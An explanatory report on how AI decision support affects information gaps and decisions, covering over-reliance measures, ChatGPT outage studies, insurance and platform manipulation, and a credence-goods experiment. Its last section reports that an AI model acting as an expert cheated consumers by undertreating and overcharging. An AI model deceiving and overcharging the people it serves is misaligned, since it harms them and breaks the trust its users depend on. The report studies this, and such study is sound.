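# AI decision support: when it closes information gaps and when it makes decisions worse

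## What information problems are and what decision support supplies

AI decision support is software that gives a person a score, a recommendation or an answer and leaves the final choice to that person. Banks use it to assess loan applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and people with no training in finance or medicine ask chatbots about their debts and symptoms. The software draws on far more data than the person could review, but the person often knows something about the case that the software's data doesn't include. Combining the two can produce better decisions than either would alone, but it can also produce worse decisions than the person would have made unaided.

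A shop owner who asks a bank for $50,000 knows things that the loan officer does not. Her largest customer may be about to leave, or she may plan to spend part of the money on something riskier than the new oven in her application. The officer also has more records than he can use in the forty minutes he has, including five years of her bank statements and tax returns and the bank's records of thousands of earlier loans to similar shops.

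When the shop owner keeps information to herself, she creates an information asymmetry, in which one party to a deal or decision knows something relevant that the other does not. The unread records illustrate a processing limit, in which the information is available but the person lacks the time, attention or skill to use it. A computer can read the records but has no direct access to what the shop owner withholds, although patterns in the records may hint at it.

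### Information that someone else holds

Asymmetries of this kind are common in ordinary markets. Borrowers know more than lenders about their own creditworthiness, sellers know more than buyers about their cars, and insurance customers know more than insurers about their risk of an accident (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Markets with Asymmetric Information*, 2001). George Akerlof, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on such asymmetries, showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that they can stop a market from working at all ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

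To put his argument in dollars, suppose that used cars are worth between nothing and $20,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. If that price is $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners who value their cars above that withdraw, and the average car on offer is now worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

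Economists call this adverse selection, in which the better-informed side decides who stays in the market and the good cases leave. Akerlof also showed that trade goes ahead when sellers know as little as buyers. The average car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, so any price in between suits both. Shared ignorance therefore does much less harm than a difference in knowledge.

Akerlof applied the idea to health insurance. As premiums rise, the people who still buy insurance are increasingly those who expect to need treatment, which pushes costs up again. An American survey from 1956 found that 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Akerlof claimed only that such figures were consistent with his argument. Lenders face the same problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, local moneylenders in India in the 1960s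 charged twice the interest of lenders in large cities. An outsider who tried to undercut them without knowing the borrowers risked attracting those least likely to repay.

Adverse selection concerns what the shop owner knows before the bank lends. Moral hazard arises afterward, because the bank cannot watch what she does with the money and she may take risks whose losses fall partly on the bank. A prediction made on the day she applies does little to reduce this problem. The bank needs later evidence of her behavior, much as a landowner who cannot watch a tenant work can measure the harvest.

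A patient with a doubtful scan is in a harder position than the car buyer or the bank. The car buyer soon finds out that he bought a lemon, and the bank finds out whether the shop owner repays. If the patient has the operation and recovers, she still cannot tell whether she would have recovered without it. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether they needed it or whether the seller did it properly. Many repairs and medical treatments are credence goods, and the expert who diagnoses the problem often also sells the repair or treatment.

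Markets had remedies for these problems long before AI. Car dealers offer guarantees, and job applicants earn degrees. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 prize, showed that a degree can work as a signal of ability only if able applicants find it sufficiently easier to earn than others do. Joseph Stiglitz, the third winner, showed with Michael Rothschild how an insurer can get customers to sort themselves by offering both full cover at a high premium and a cheaper policy that leaves the customer with part of any loss. People who expect to claim choose full cover. Both remedies impose burdens, since applicants in Spence's model spend years studying and careful people in the insurance model go without full cover. Much of the hope that AI will make markets more efficient is that it will provide the same information with smaller burdens.

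### Information that is there but too much to use

A different line of research deals with problems like the loan officer's unread files. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that decision-makers know their options, the possible outcomes of each and the value of every outcome, and that they compute the best choice. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity. He illustrated the scale of the problem with chess, where eight moves by each player from a mid-game position allow about a septillion legal sequences (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Simon cut the number of sequences he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly won positions.

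People do something similar outside chess. A house seller in Simon's paper sets $15,000 as an acceptable price and judges each offer against it as it arrives, without working out the best price the market could yield. Bounded rationality is economists' term for choosing within the limits of one's information and computing capacity, and satisficing is their term for settling for a good enough option. A loan officer who turns away everyone with two missed payments is also satisficing. He can apply his rule in seconds, but he turns away some people who would have repaid.

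Simon later described the scarce resource as attention. In a 1971 essay, from which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages, he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The reader bears most of the cost, since the time spent reading a newspaper is worth more than its price. Simon concluded that an information system reduces the demands on an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out.

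A credit score reduces a thick file to one number, but a chatbot's reply may give the user more to read. Someone who asks one question and gets three pages back also has to decide whether to believe them. Generative AI has made plausible text easy to produce, and *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) discusses an argument by Cao and colleagues that organisations still check such material with methods suited to a smaller volume.

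### From data to a decision

A system like the bank's uses a model, a program that learns from records of past cases which features went with which outcomes. Given the details of a new case, the model predicts the outcome. The officer may see the prediction as a score (a 20% chance of default) or as a recommendation (refuse). A conversational assistant answers in prose, which it generates from patterns in a vast body of text, often without stating any probability. The officer then combines what he sees with his own information, meaning what he knows about the case without the AI. For example, he may have visited the shop and seen the queue.

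A decision-maker also needs to know what he is trying to achieve. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction, which is estimating what will happen. They use "judgement" to mean working out what each possible outcome would be worth.

The same prediction can justify different decisions. Suppose the bank earns $2,000 if the shop owner repays and loses $10,000 if she defaults. With a 20% chance of default, the loan's expected value is 0.8 × $2,000 − 0.2 × $10,000 = −$400, so the bank should refuse. A community lender with the same figures might value a surviving shop on the high street at a further $2,000. For that lender, the loan has an expected value of $1,200, so it should lend. The bank breaks even at a default risk of about 17%, and the community lender at about 29%.

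An officer who is given a score does this weighing himself or herself. When the system recommends refusal instead, whoever chose the cut-off has already done the weighing, and an officer who sees only the word "refuse" cannot tell whose aims it reflects.

Judgement takes effort because somebody has to think through each possible situation and decide what it would be worth. Agrawal and colleagues find in their model that prediction and judgement are complements, so improving one makes the other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) qualify this in a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers it for others, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. These results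 are theoretical and don't show how often that happens in a real bank.

### When a recommendation makes a decision worse

In this report, a decision is inappropriate when the system's recommendation made it worse, for the aims it should serve, than the decision the person would have reached alone. For example, the officer might have seen the queue and be about to lend, with good reason, when the system recommends refusal because its data predate the shop's move to a busier street. If he defers to the system and refuses, his decision is inappropriate because he would have made the better decision, to lend, without it.

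Under-reliance is a different failure, in which a person gives a recommendation less weight than its accuracy warrants. If the system correctly flags a bad loan and the officer lends anyway, the bank loses money, but the recommendation has done no harm, because he would have lent without it.

A good decision can have a bad result. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical recorded details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Anyone who judges decisions by their results must say that the loan officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although he could not tell the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, which is good if the person follows the AI when it is more likely to be right. If the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure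 person should follow the AI, even in the rare case when it is wrong.

Experimenters still mostly count results, and over many cases good and bad luck tend to even out. They sort the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

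An override is any human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Automation bias, the habit of giving automated advice too much weight, tends to produce over-reliance. Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no loan decision gives the right answer, but a doctor choosing among a dozen possible diagnoses can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one.

Some decisions counted as over-reliance were not made worse by the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and set out the eight possible sequences of first decision, advice and final decision. The traditional method, which ten of the studies used, counts people as over-reliant if they start out wrong and stay wrong after receiving wrong advice, or if they start out right and switch to wrong advice. Only those who switched are worse off for having received the advice.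 *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition that counts only people who give up a correct first decision. Agreement with the AI is even weaker evidence of over-reliance, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, since people may have reached the same answer by themselves.

The narrower count requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision, saw the advice and could then revise. A loan officer who opens a file with the score already on the screen leaves no record of his initial judgment, so a study of real lending has to compare him with officers who work without the score. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, so they give only limited evidence about loan officers or doctors.

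Two recent experiments show how much results depend on which cases are counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct advice. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, though, the share misled rose above 10%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counted all trials with wrong advice and found that participants corrected it in 40.0% of them, or 37.7% when an explanation came with the advice, a difference well within chance. In some of the other 60%, participants would presumably have erred without the advice, so that share does not measure how often the advice caused an error. The tasks also differed, so neither experiment gives a general rate of harm.

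Even an accurate table can suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 5 of the 80 right ones. The person makes 23 errors, three more than if they had followed every recommendation. Yet this looks like clear over-reliance, because 18 of the errors came from following bad advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify this contradiction in published experiments.

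Their solution defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares it with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information. They then split the shortfall in results into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Telling an officer to trust the system more or less would not help if he already defers to it as often as he should, but on the wrong files.

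All these measures assume that there is a right answer and that somebody eventually learns it. Personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, so the table's categories may not apply to it. A credence good does have a right answer, but the buyer may never learn it. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation that an AI recommended cannot tell whether following the recommendation was correct reliance or over-reliance.

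## How AI analysis can narrow information gaps

AI might help the loan officer analyze the files he hasn't read and learn some of what the shop owner keeps to herself. Marwala and Hurwitz (2015) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Asymmetric Information Theory* that AI would narrow such gaps enough to change whole markets.

Marwala and Hurwitz start their argument with the amount of data that machines can analyze. Some of it contains latent information, meaning facts that nobody wrote down but that patterns in the data imply. Such information makes screening easier. Screening is economists' term for methods, like the insurer's two policies, that get the better-informed side to reveal what it knows. An AI could instead build a profile of the customer from the internet. Marwala and Hurwitz expect this profile to be more accurate than the customer's own account, because people forget or withhold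 things.

If equally capable AI agents also do the trading and search the same sources, they will end up with similar information. Information asymmetry falls and the market becomes more efficient, meaning that prices reflect more of the available information. Marwala and Hurwitz also predict that trade will shrink, because many deals happen only when the two sides know different things. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories* (Marwala and Hurwitz, 2017) repeats the claims about asymmetry and efficiency. The 2015 paper reports no measurements, so each step of the argument needs support from other sources.

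In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used language models whose knowledge stopped at a fixed date. From public text published before that date, the models extracted information associated with companies' later performance and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured at the time. Investors could have read the same text but had apparently left part of it unused.

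A bank's AI might do something similar with the shop owner's statements. If her largest customer has started paying late, the AI may detect the pattern before she mentions it. But it can't detect a plan to spend the loan on something riskier than an oven until she acts on it. For the same reason, access to the same sources doesn't guarantee equal information. Two AI agents that search the same internet have the same public information about a used car, but the car's owner also has information from driving it.

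### Whether better information means more trade or less

Marwala and Hurwitz illustrate their prediction about trade with a seller who thinks a good is worth $10 and a buyer who thinks it is worth $15. They settle on $13, so the seller believes he has gained $3 and the buyer believes he has gained $2. Marwala and Hurwitz argue that the two would not make the deal if both knew the good's true value.

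Full information removes the reason to trade only if the good is worth the same to everybody. If a buyer and a seller value it differently only because they are guessing at next week's price, one side's gain is the other's loss. But a baking tray may be worth $15 to a baker and only $10 to a café that has stopped baking. Both can know everything about the tray and still gain from the sale.

Like the tray, each of Akerlof's cars is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Asymmetric information prevents the sale, so reducing the asymmetry should increase trade. A version of the earlier used-car example shows how little information this can take. Suppose owners' values are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and each car is still worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Without further information, this market unravels too.

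Now suppose that an AI inspects every car and tells buyers only which band it falls in, from *a* to *b* dollars of value to its owner. All the owners in a band will sell only if the price reaches *b*. The average car in the band is worth (*a* + *b*)/2 to its owner and 1.5 times that, or 0.75(*a* + *b*), to a buyer. Buyers will therefore pay *b* if

0.75(*a* + *b*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *b* ≤ 3*a*.

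| What buyers know about the car's value to its owner | Average worth to a buyer | Price at which every owner sells | Cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $10,000 (no inspection) | $7,500 | $10,000 | None |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | Those valued up to $6,000 |
| $4,000 to $10,000 | $10,500 | $10,000 | All |

In the middle row the band is too wide, so the owners of the best cars withdraw, but sales continue up to a price of 3*a*, which is $6,000. The AI does not have to value any car to the nearest thousand dollars, because three well-chosen bands are enough for nearly the whole market: $3,333 to $10,000, $1,111 to $3,333, and $370 to $1,111. Only the cheapest 3.7% of cars then stay unsold, and they account for little more than 0.1% of the possible gains from trade.

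The grade helps only if buyers receive it and believe it. If only the dealer sees the inspection, buyers are no better informed than before, and the dealer may know more. Grading errors also matter. Suppose some cars graded $4,000 to $10,000 really belong below $4,000 and are worth $3,000 on average to a buyer. Once more than one in 15 cars with that grade is misgraded this way, the average value to a buyer falls below $10,000 and the owners of the best cars begin to leave. Owners of bad cars also have a strong incentive to fool the inspection.

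Credit scoring works on the same principle, although better information can reduce lending as well as increase it. The bank in the earlier example gains $2,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $10,000 when a borrower defaults. Suppose that half its applicants have a 10% risk of default and half have a 30% risk. If the officer cannot tell them apart, each looks like a 20% risk, and the bank refuses everyone. New data, such as a shop's daily card takings, might let a model separate the two groups. The bank would then expect to earn $800 on each loan to the safer half and would lend to them.

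With risks of 5% and 25%, the opposite happens. The average is 15%, so without the new data the bank lends to everyone and expects to earn $200 per loan. With the data, it turns away the riskier half. The bank gains in both cases, but here some shops lose loans they would otherwise have had.

Company shares are closer to what Marwala and Hurwitz had in mind. A share pays the same dividends to whoever holds it, so many people trade because they think they know something the other side doesn't. If everyone had the same information and read it the same way, much of that trading should disappear, leaving trades by people who need cash or want to spread their risks.

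### What happened when investors gained or lost ChatGPT

Stock markets also provide most of the measurements, because investors suddenly gained access to ChatGPT in late 2022 and lost it several times without warning. Researchers can't directly observe who knows what, so they rely on indirect signs.

| Measure | Why it may reflect asymmetry | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell | Dealers widen it when they fear trading with someone better informed | Volatile prices, few traders |
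| Trading volume | People trade on information that others lack | Need for cash, attention to news |
| Price impact, how far a trade moves the price | Others suspect that the trader knows something | Few orders waiting on the other side |
| Forecast error | Analysts know less than managers about the company | Earnings become harder to predict |
| Forecast dispersion, how much analysts disagree | Analysts hold different information | Analysts read the same facts differently |

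On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, so it served as a natural experiment. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied 177 financial analysts who forecast the earnings of 112 Italian companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy, judging by their office phone numbers. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast relative to analysts abroad covering the same company, so a change in the company's fortunes cannot explain the difference.

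*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, also found that forecasts became less accurate. The negative effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT was the cause.

Bid–ask spreads on Italian shares also widened, by roughly 1.5 standard deviations according to the 2023 working paper. That is surprisingly large, given that ChatGPT was blocked for only one month and determined users could still reach it through a foreign server. The differences between companies are more persuasive than the size of the increase. Spreads widened less at companies with more foreign and institutional shareholders, who either kept their access to ChatGPT or had other ways to analyze a company. Share prices also reacted more strongly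 to earnings announcements, which is consistent with prices having reflected less of the news beforehand.

Trading in Italian shares fell during the ban, whereas Marwala and Hurwitz would expect more trade without AI. The fall was no longer statistically significant when Bertomeu and colleagues used only British companies for comparison.

Shorter interruptions appear to have had a similar effect on trading. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied American shares during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an account from the researchers' university, describes eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell, especially in shares of companies that had just released news. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10%, but Lee, in *Accounting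 for AI in the stock market*, a later account from the same university, puts it at roughly 6%. Volume fell markedly only about half an hour into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders.

Marwala and Hurwitz imagined a market in which all the traders are equally capable machines. In 2023 only some investors used ChatGPT, so the tool could give people new reasons to trade. The two results don't refute Marwala and Hurwitz's prediction, but they show that it is a poor guide to the period in which a tool is spreading.

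Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) reported in the working paper *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that spreads narrowed during ChatGPT outages, whereas they widened during Italy's month-long ban. Both results could be right. In a two-hour outage, well-informed traders who rely on the tool may pause, so dealers face less risk of trading with someone better informed. In a month-long ban, small local investors may fall further behind those who still have access, which raises that risk. If spreads can move either way when AI becomes unavailable, a change in spreads alone is poor evidence that AI reduces information asymmetry.

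A third study covers company filings, which are public but hard for most people to follow. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes how Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh scored companies by how well an AI could turn their filings into useful insight for a nonexpert. Companies with detailed, complex filings, where there is more to explain, tended to score higher. After ChatGPT's release, signs of informed trading fell at the high-scoring companies, as did measures of information asymmetry and trading costs.

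The university's summary, which AI wrote and a staff member edited, doesn't include the sizes of these effects. The design is also weaker than the Italian one because ChatGPT became available once and remained available, so anything else that changed for companies with complex filings after November 2022 could have contributed to the results.

Signs of informed trading fell both when ChatGPT arrived and when it went down. Perhaps ordinary investors caught up after it arrived, while its heavy users stopped trading during the outages. Researchers disagree about whether small investors or institutions have gained more. Koziatek (2025) reports in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* that a study coauthored by the accounting professor Xiumin Martin found that small investors now trade more like institutions around quarterly earnings calls. But trading fell more among institutions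 than among small investors during the outages, and Chong reports that the researchers who studied the outages concluded that AI adds to institutions' advantage.

*Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) reports preliminary evidence against the hopeful view that AI analysis narrows information gaps. After Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and differed more from one another, particularly for large companies. Ko and colleagues treat both changes as signs of greater asymmetry. The wider disagreement could be harmless, since analysts may use the time they save to do separate research and then disagree because each has learned something different. The larger error in their average forecast is harder to explain as harmless.

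### When the person has too much to read

AI may give analysts more material than they can use. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Generative AI for Analysts* by studying FactSet, a financial data service that added AI to its platform in December 2023. Using 46,853 report-company pairs from American analysts' reports, they compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that used other services. After the change, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics, and were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement.

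Their forecasts nevertheless became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex sets of companies, worked in small teams or had to revise several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues also trained a machine-learning program to predict earnings from the same information, and its accuracy did not decline. The information was therefore probably as good as before, but the analysts lacked the attention to use it. One weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used its AI.

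In one case, a tool reduced the work of choosing health insurance. Americans over 65 can get Medicare, their public insurance, through private plans that differ in premiums, deductibles, drug coverage and the doctors they include. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied a large exchange where about 800 agents helped retirees choose. The agents earned the same bonus whichever of these private plans a customer picked, so they had no financial reason to steer anyone toward a bad one, and any mistakes are more likely to reflect the difficulty of the task.

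In 2015, before the exchange built AI into the agents' software, the average customer ended up with a plan that cost $1,260 more than the cheapest suitable option, or 30% of total costs. Premiums are easy to see, while a customer's future medical bills take work to estimate. Customers' choices responded six to seven times as strongly to premiums as to the bills they could expect to pay themselves.

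By 2017 the software collected the customer's age, sex, location and regular prescriptions, and returned a score and a cost estimate for each plan. Agents and customers now gave almost equal weight to premiums and expected bills. Gruber and colleagues calculated which of the 2017 plans people would have chosen if agents and customers had still weighed plans as they did in 2015. Those choices would have been $278 worse on average. This difference is about a fifth of the 2015 loss, so most of the gap between actual and ideal choices apparently remained.

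The $278 figure comes from comparing two sets of modeled choices, not from comparing customers whose agents had the tool with customers in the same year whose agents lacked it. Other changes between 2015 and 2017 could therefore have affected the result. In *Managing Intelligence*, a 2021 revision of the paper, Gruber, Handel and colleagues checked for one such change and found no general move toward better plans in the same local markets. All four researchers own stakes in Picwell, which makes the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

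The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, so an agent's results did not depend on getting easier customers. Customers whose agent chose plans that scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points less likely to change plans the following year. The tool helped the weakest fifth of agents most and made little difference to the best fifth. Calls, which had averaged 59 minutes, became about 20% shorter.

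The agents also kept using their own information. The tool did not account for how wide a choice of doctors each plan offered, but this factor affected the final choices as much in 2017 as in 2015. A tool that covers only part of a decision can draw attention away from the rest, but this one apparently did not.

Better individual choices caused a problem for the insurance market. When people choose badly, some healthy customers end up in generous plans and help pay for the sick ones. With better advice, sick people move toward generous plans and healthy people toward cheaper ones. Gruber and colleagues found more of this sorting after the tool was introduced and warned that adverse selection could worsen if everyone used such a tool. Customers already knew more about their health than insurers did, and the tool helped them act on that knowledge.

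### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Even a very good AI is unlikely to remove information gaps from financial markets. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in 1980 with what economists call the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Suppose that reading a company's filings properly takes $1,000 of an analyst's time. Analysts will do it only if they expect to earn at least that much by buying underpriced shares or selling overpriced ones. As they trade, the price moves toward what the filings imply.

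Prices must stay wrong by enough for the people who correct them to recover what they spend on research. If the price reflected everything in the filings, someone who had never opened them could buy at that price and do as well as the analyst, while saving $1,000. Everyone would then prefer to skip the reading, so nobody would trade on the filings and the price could not reflect them.

AI lowers the cost of analyzing published information. If an analysis costs only $50, more people will do it, and market prices will get closer to the truth before further analysis stops being profitable. Some pricing error has to remain as long as analysis costs anything, because people need to earn enough from finding errors to cover that cost. AI does much less to lower the cost of learning unpublished facts, such as how many trucks leave a factory each day.

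The gains to early users fit this account. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4% a year higher than hedge funds that didn't, while other kinds of funds gained nothing. The hedge funds' use of AI made prices more efficient but at first increased information asymmetry. If the paradox holds here, the extra returns should shrink as more funds adopt the same tools.

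Grossman and Stiglitz assume that people who do the reading learn something true. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* describes a theoretical market where investors who rely on language models also share the models' mistakes. In this theoretical market, efficiency first rises and then falls as more investors adopt language models. Prices took longer to absorb information during ChatGPT outages, which is evidence for the initial rise.

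Qiang Cheng, one of the researchers behind the outage study, told Lee that the gains he measured came from a market in which relatively few people used ChatGPT to trade. He also worries that if nearly everyone relied on one AI tool that had worked from false information, the whole market could move in the wrong direction. An investor who had studied the company independently might see the error, but other investors might not listen if 98% of the market was trading the other way.

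## When AI moves the information advantage to the other side

Whether AI helps the less-informed side of a deal depends on who controls it and whose aims it serves. The AI tool that helped American retirees choose health insurance scored plans by how well they suited the customer. An insurer could use similar predictions to find customers who would put up with a bad plan.

Sellers may use AI to learn things about customers that the customers don't know. Advisers may use it to steer clients toward whatever pays the adviser most. Even people who use AI on their own behalf may be unable to tell whether the system they chose is any good.

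### Sellers that know more about their customers than the customers do

In Akerlof's account of health insurance, customers know more about their own risk than insurers do. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez argue in *Inverse selection* (2026) that big data and AI can reverse this. In their model, two facts determine a customer's risk. The customer knows one of them, and only the insurer knows how the two are correlated.

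Suppose a driver knows that she drives mostly at night, but not whether this makes her more or less risky to insure. Roads are emptier at night but also darker. The insurer knows from millions of records that night drivers in her region tend to use more dangerous roads. Each year 10% of these night drivers make a claim, compared with 4% of day drivers, and a claim costs $10,000.

If half of all drivers belong to each group and none know the pattern, they all expect to lose $700 a year. The insurer can sell them the same full cover at the highest price they will accept. Drivers know when they drive, but they can't use this knowledge because they don't know that it predicts their losses. If they find out, day drivers will expect to lose only $400 and may refuse to pay $700, while night drivers will gladly pay it. The insurer then faces ordinary adverse selection again.

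The insurer could earn more from night drivers by selling them a separate, more expensive policy, but its price list would then reveal what it has learned from its data. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between obfuscation and price discrimination. In their model, the insurer does best when it offers contracts that treat the customer's information as irrelevant for some statistical patterns, and lets the customer learn the pattern in full for all others.

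Customers can protect themselves to some extent by studying the insurer's price list for clues about their own driving. In the 2023 version of their paper, Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez concluded that this ability limits what the insurer gains from its data, and that profits rise substantially when customers don't draw such inferences. Few people read a price list this way, so the second case may be more realistic.

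In the 2023 version, forcing the insurer to publish its statistics reduces total surplus as well as the insurer's profit, and so does competition. The example of the night drivers suggests a possible reason. While nobody outside the company knows who is riskier, everyone can buy full cover. Once customers know, the insurer may have to sort them with a menu like the one Rothschild and Stiglitz described, in which low-risk customers buy only partial cover. Day drivers might still prefer to know, since they would stop paying for night drivers' accidents. All of this is theory, and it doesn't show how often real insurers have such an advantage.

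A platform can also exploit what customers haven't yet learned about a product. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues call this behavioral manipulation. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and the user only slowly discovers how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are for a while. AI lets the platform learn which products are glossy. Users benefit from AI if the gloss wears off quickly. If it lasts, the platform can profit by offering glossy products of low quality, and a larger catalogue gives it more of them to offer. The danger is therefore greater with a savings product whose flaws take ten years to show than with a game that bores people after one evening.

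Platforms can steer what people choose. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, review evidence that adding a song to a popular Spotify playlist causes more people to listen to it, and that Amazon shoppers seldom look beyond the first couple of search results. They also cite an estimate that Netflix's algorithms recommend 75% of what its customers watch, but note that people would have found some of it anyway. None of these findings measures whether customers later regretted their choices, so they show that manipulation is possible but not how much occurs.

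### Experts who profit from the wrong treatment

Unlike someone who buys a glossy product, the buyer of a credence good, such as a car repair, may never find out what it is worth. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied what happens when AI enters markets for such services, using a game that economists had already run with human subjects.

Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only an expert can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the consumer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. The experts post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. Each consumer then either stays out of the market and keeps 1.6, or chooses an expert, who diagnoses the problem perfectly and for free. Anyone who goes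 to an expert has to pay, even if the treatment fails.

Experts can undertreat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, overtreat by giving the expensive one for a small problem, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Erlei compared markets with no rules against such cheating to markets with one of two rules. Under verifiability, consumers can see which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price of that treatment. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem but can still overcharge.

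If every expert treated honestly, the consumer and the expert would together gain an average of 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6. With no rules, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one, which lowers the average total gain to 0.5 × (0 − 2) + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 3. Consumers who expect this will pay at most 3, because they have only an even chance of getting the 10 and could keep 1.6 by staying out.

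Suppose every consumer has a private AI that correctly diagnoses their problem, but experts still give everyone the cheap treatment. Consumers with small problems go to an expert. Those with big problems know the treatment will fail, so they don't go.

| | Gain if the problem is small | Gain if the problem is big | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private diagnosis, always the cheap treatment | 8 | −2 | 3 |
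| Correct private diagnosis, always the cheap treatment | 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Honest treatment | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The AI prevents useless treatments, which raises the average gain from 3 to 4.8, but nobody with a big problem gets it solved. These consumers would pay 7 for the expensive treatment. They stay away because they cannot verify that they would receive it, and a selfish expert would charge them 7 and provide the cheap one.

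Who benefits from the diagnosis depends on competition among experts. If competition keeps the price at 3, consumers end up with an average of 4.3, up from 2 without the AI. But a single expert who knew that only people with small problems would come could charge them 8. Consumers would then average 1.8, slightly less than without the AI.

#### What people and AI systems did in the game

Erlei ran the game with four combinations of players: only people, only AI, human consumers with AI experts, and human consumers with human experts who could hand their decisions to an AI. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The table covers the first three combinations, and its ranges reflect different versions of the AI expert. Efficiency is the players' income as a share of the most they could have earned.

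| Market | Consumers who went to an expert, no rules | Consumers who went to an expert, liability | Efficiency, no rules | Efficiency, liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consumers, human experts | 66% | 78% | 61% | 84% |
| Human consumers, AI experts | 44–50% | 77–78% | 37–38% | 83–84% |
| AI consumers, AI experts | 0% | 100% | 27% | 100% |

Human markets did fairly well without rules because most experts were more honest than a selfish player would be. Only 15 to 20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four consumers, so consumers had some reason to trust the experts.

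With no rules, Claude, acting as the expert, undertreated and overcharged when told to maximize its own income, and it tended strongly to cheat when given no goal. AI consumers expected this and stayed out of the market, even when the experts had been told to be fair, because the consumers couldn't see those instructions. Verifiability didn't change this, but all of the consumers entered when experts were liable.

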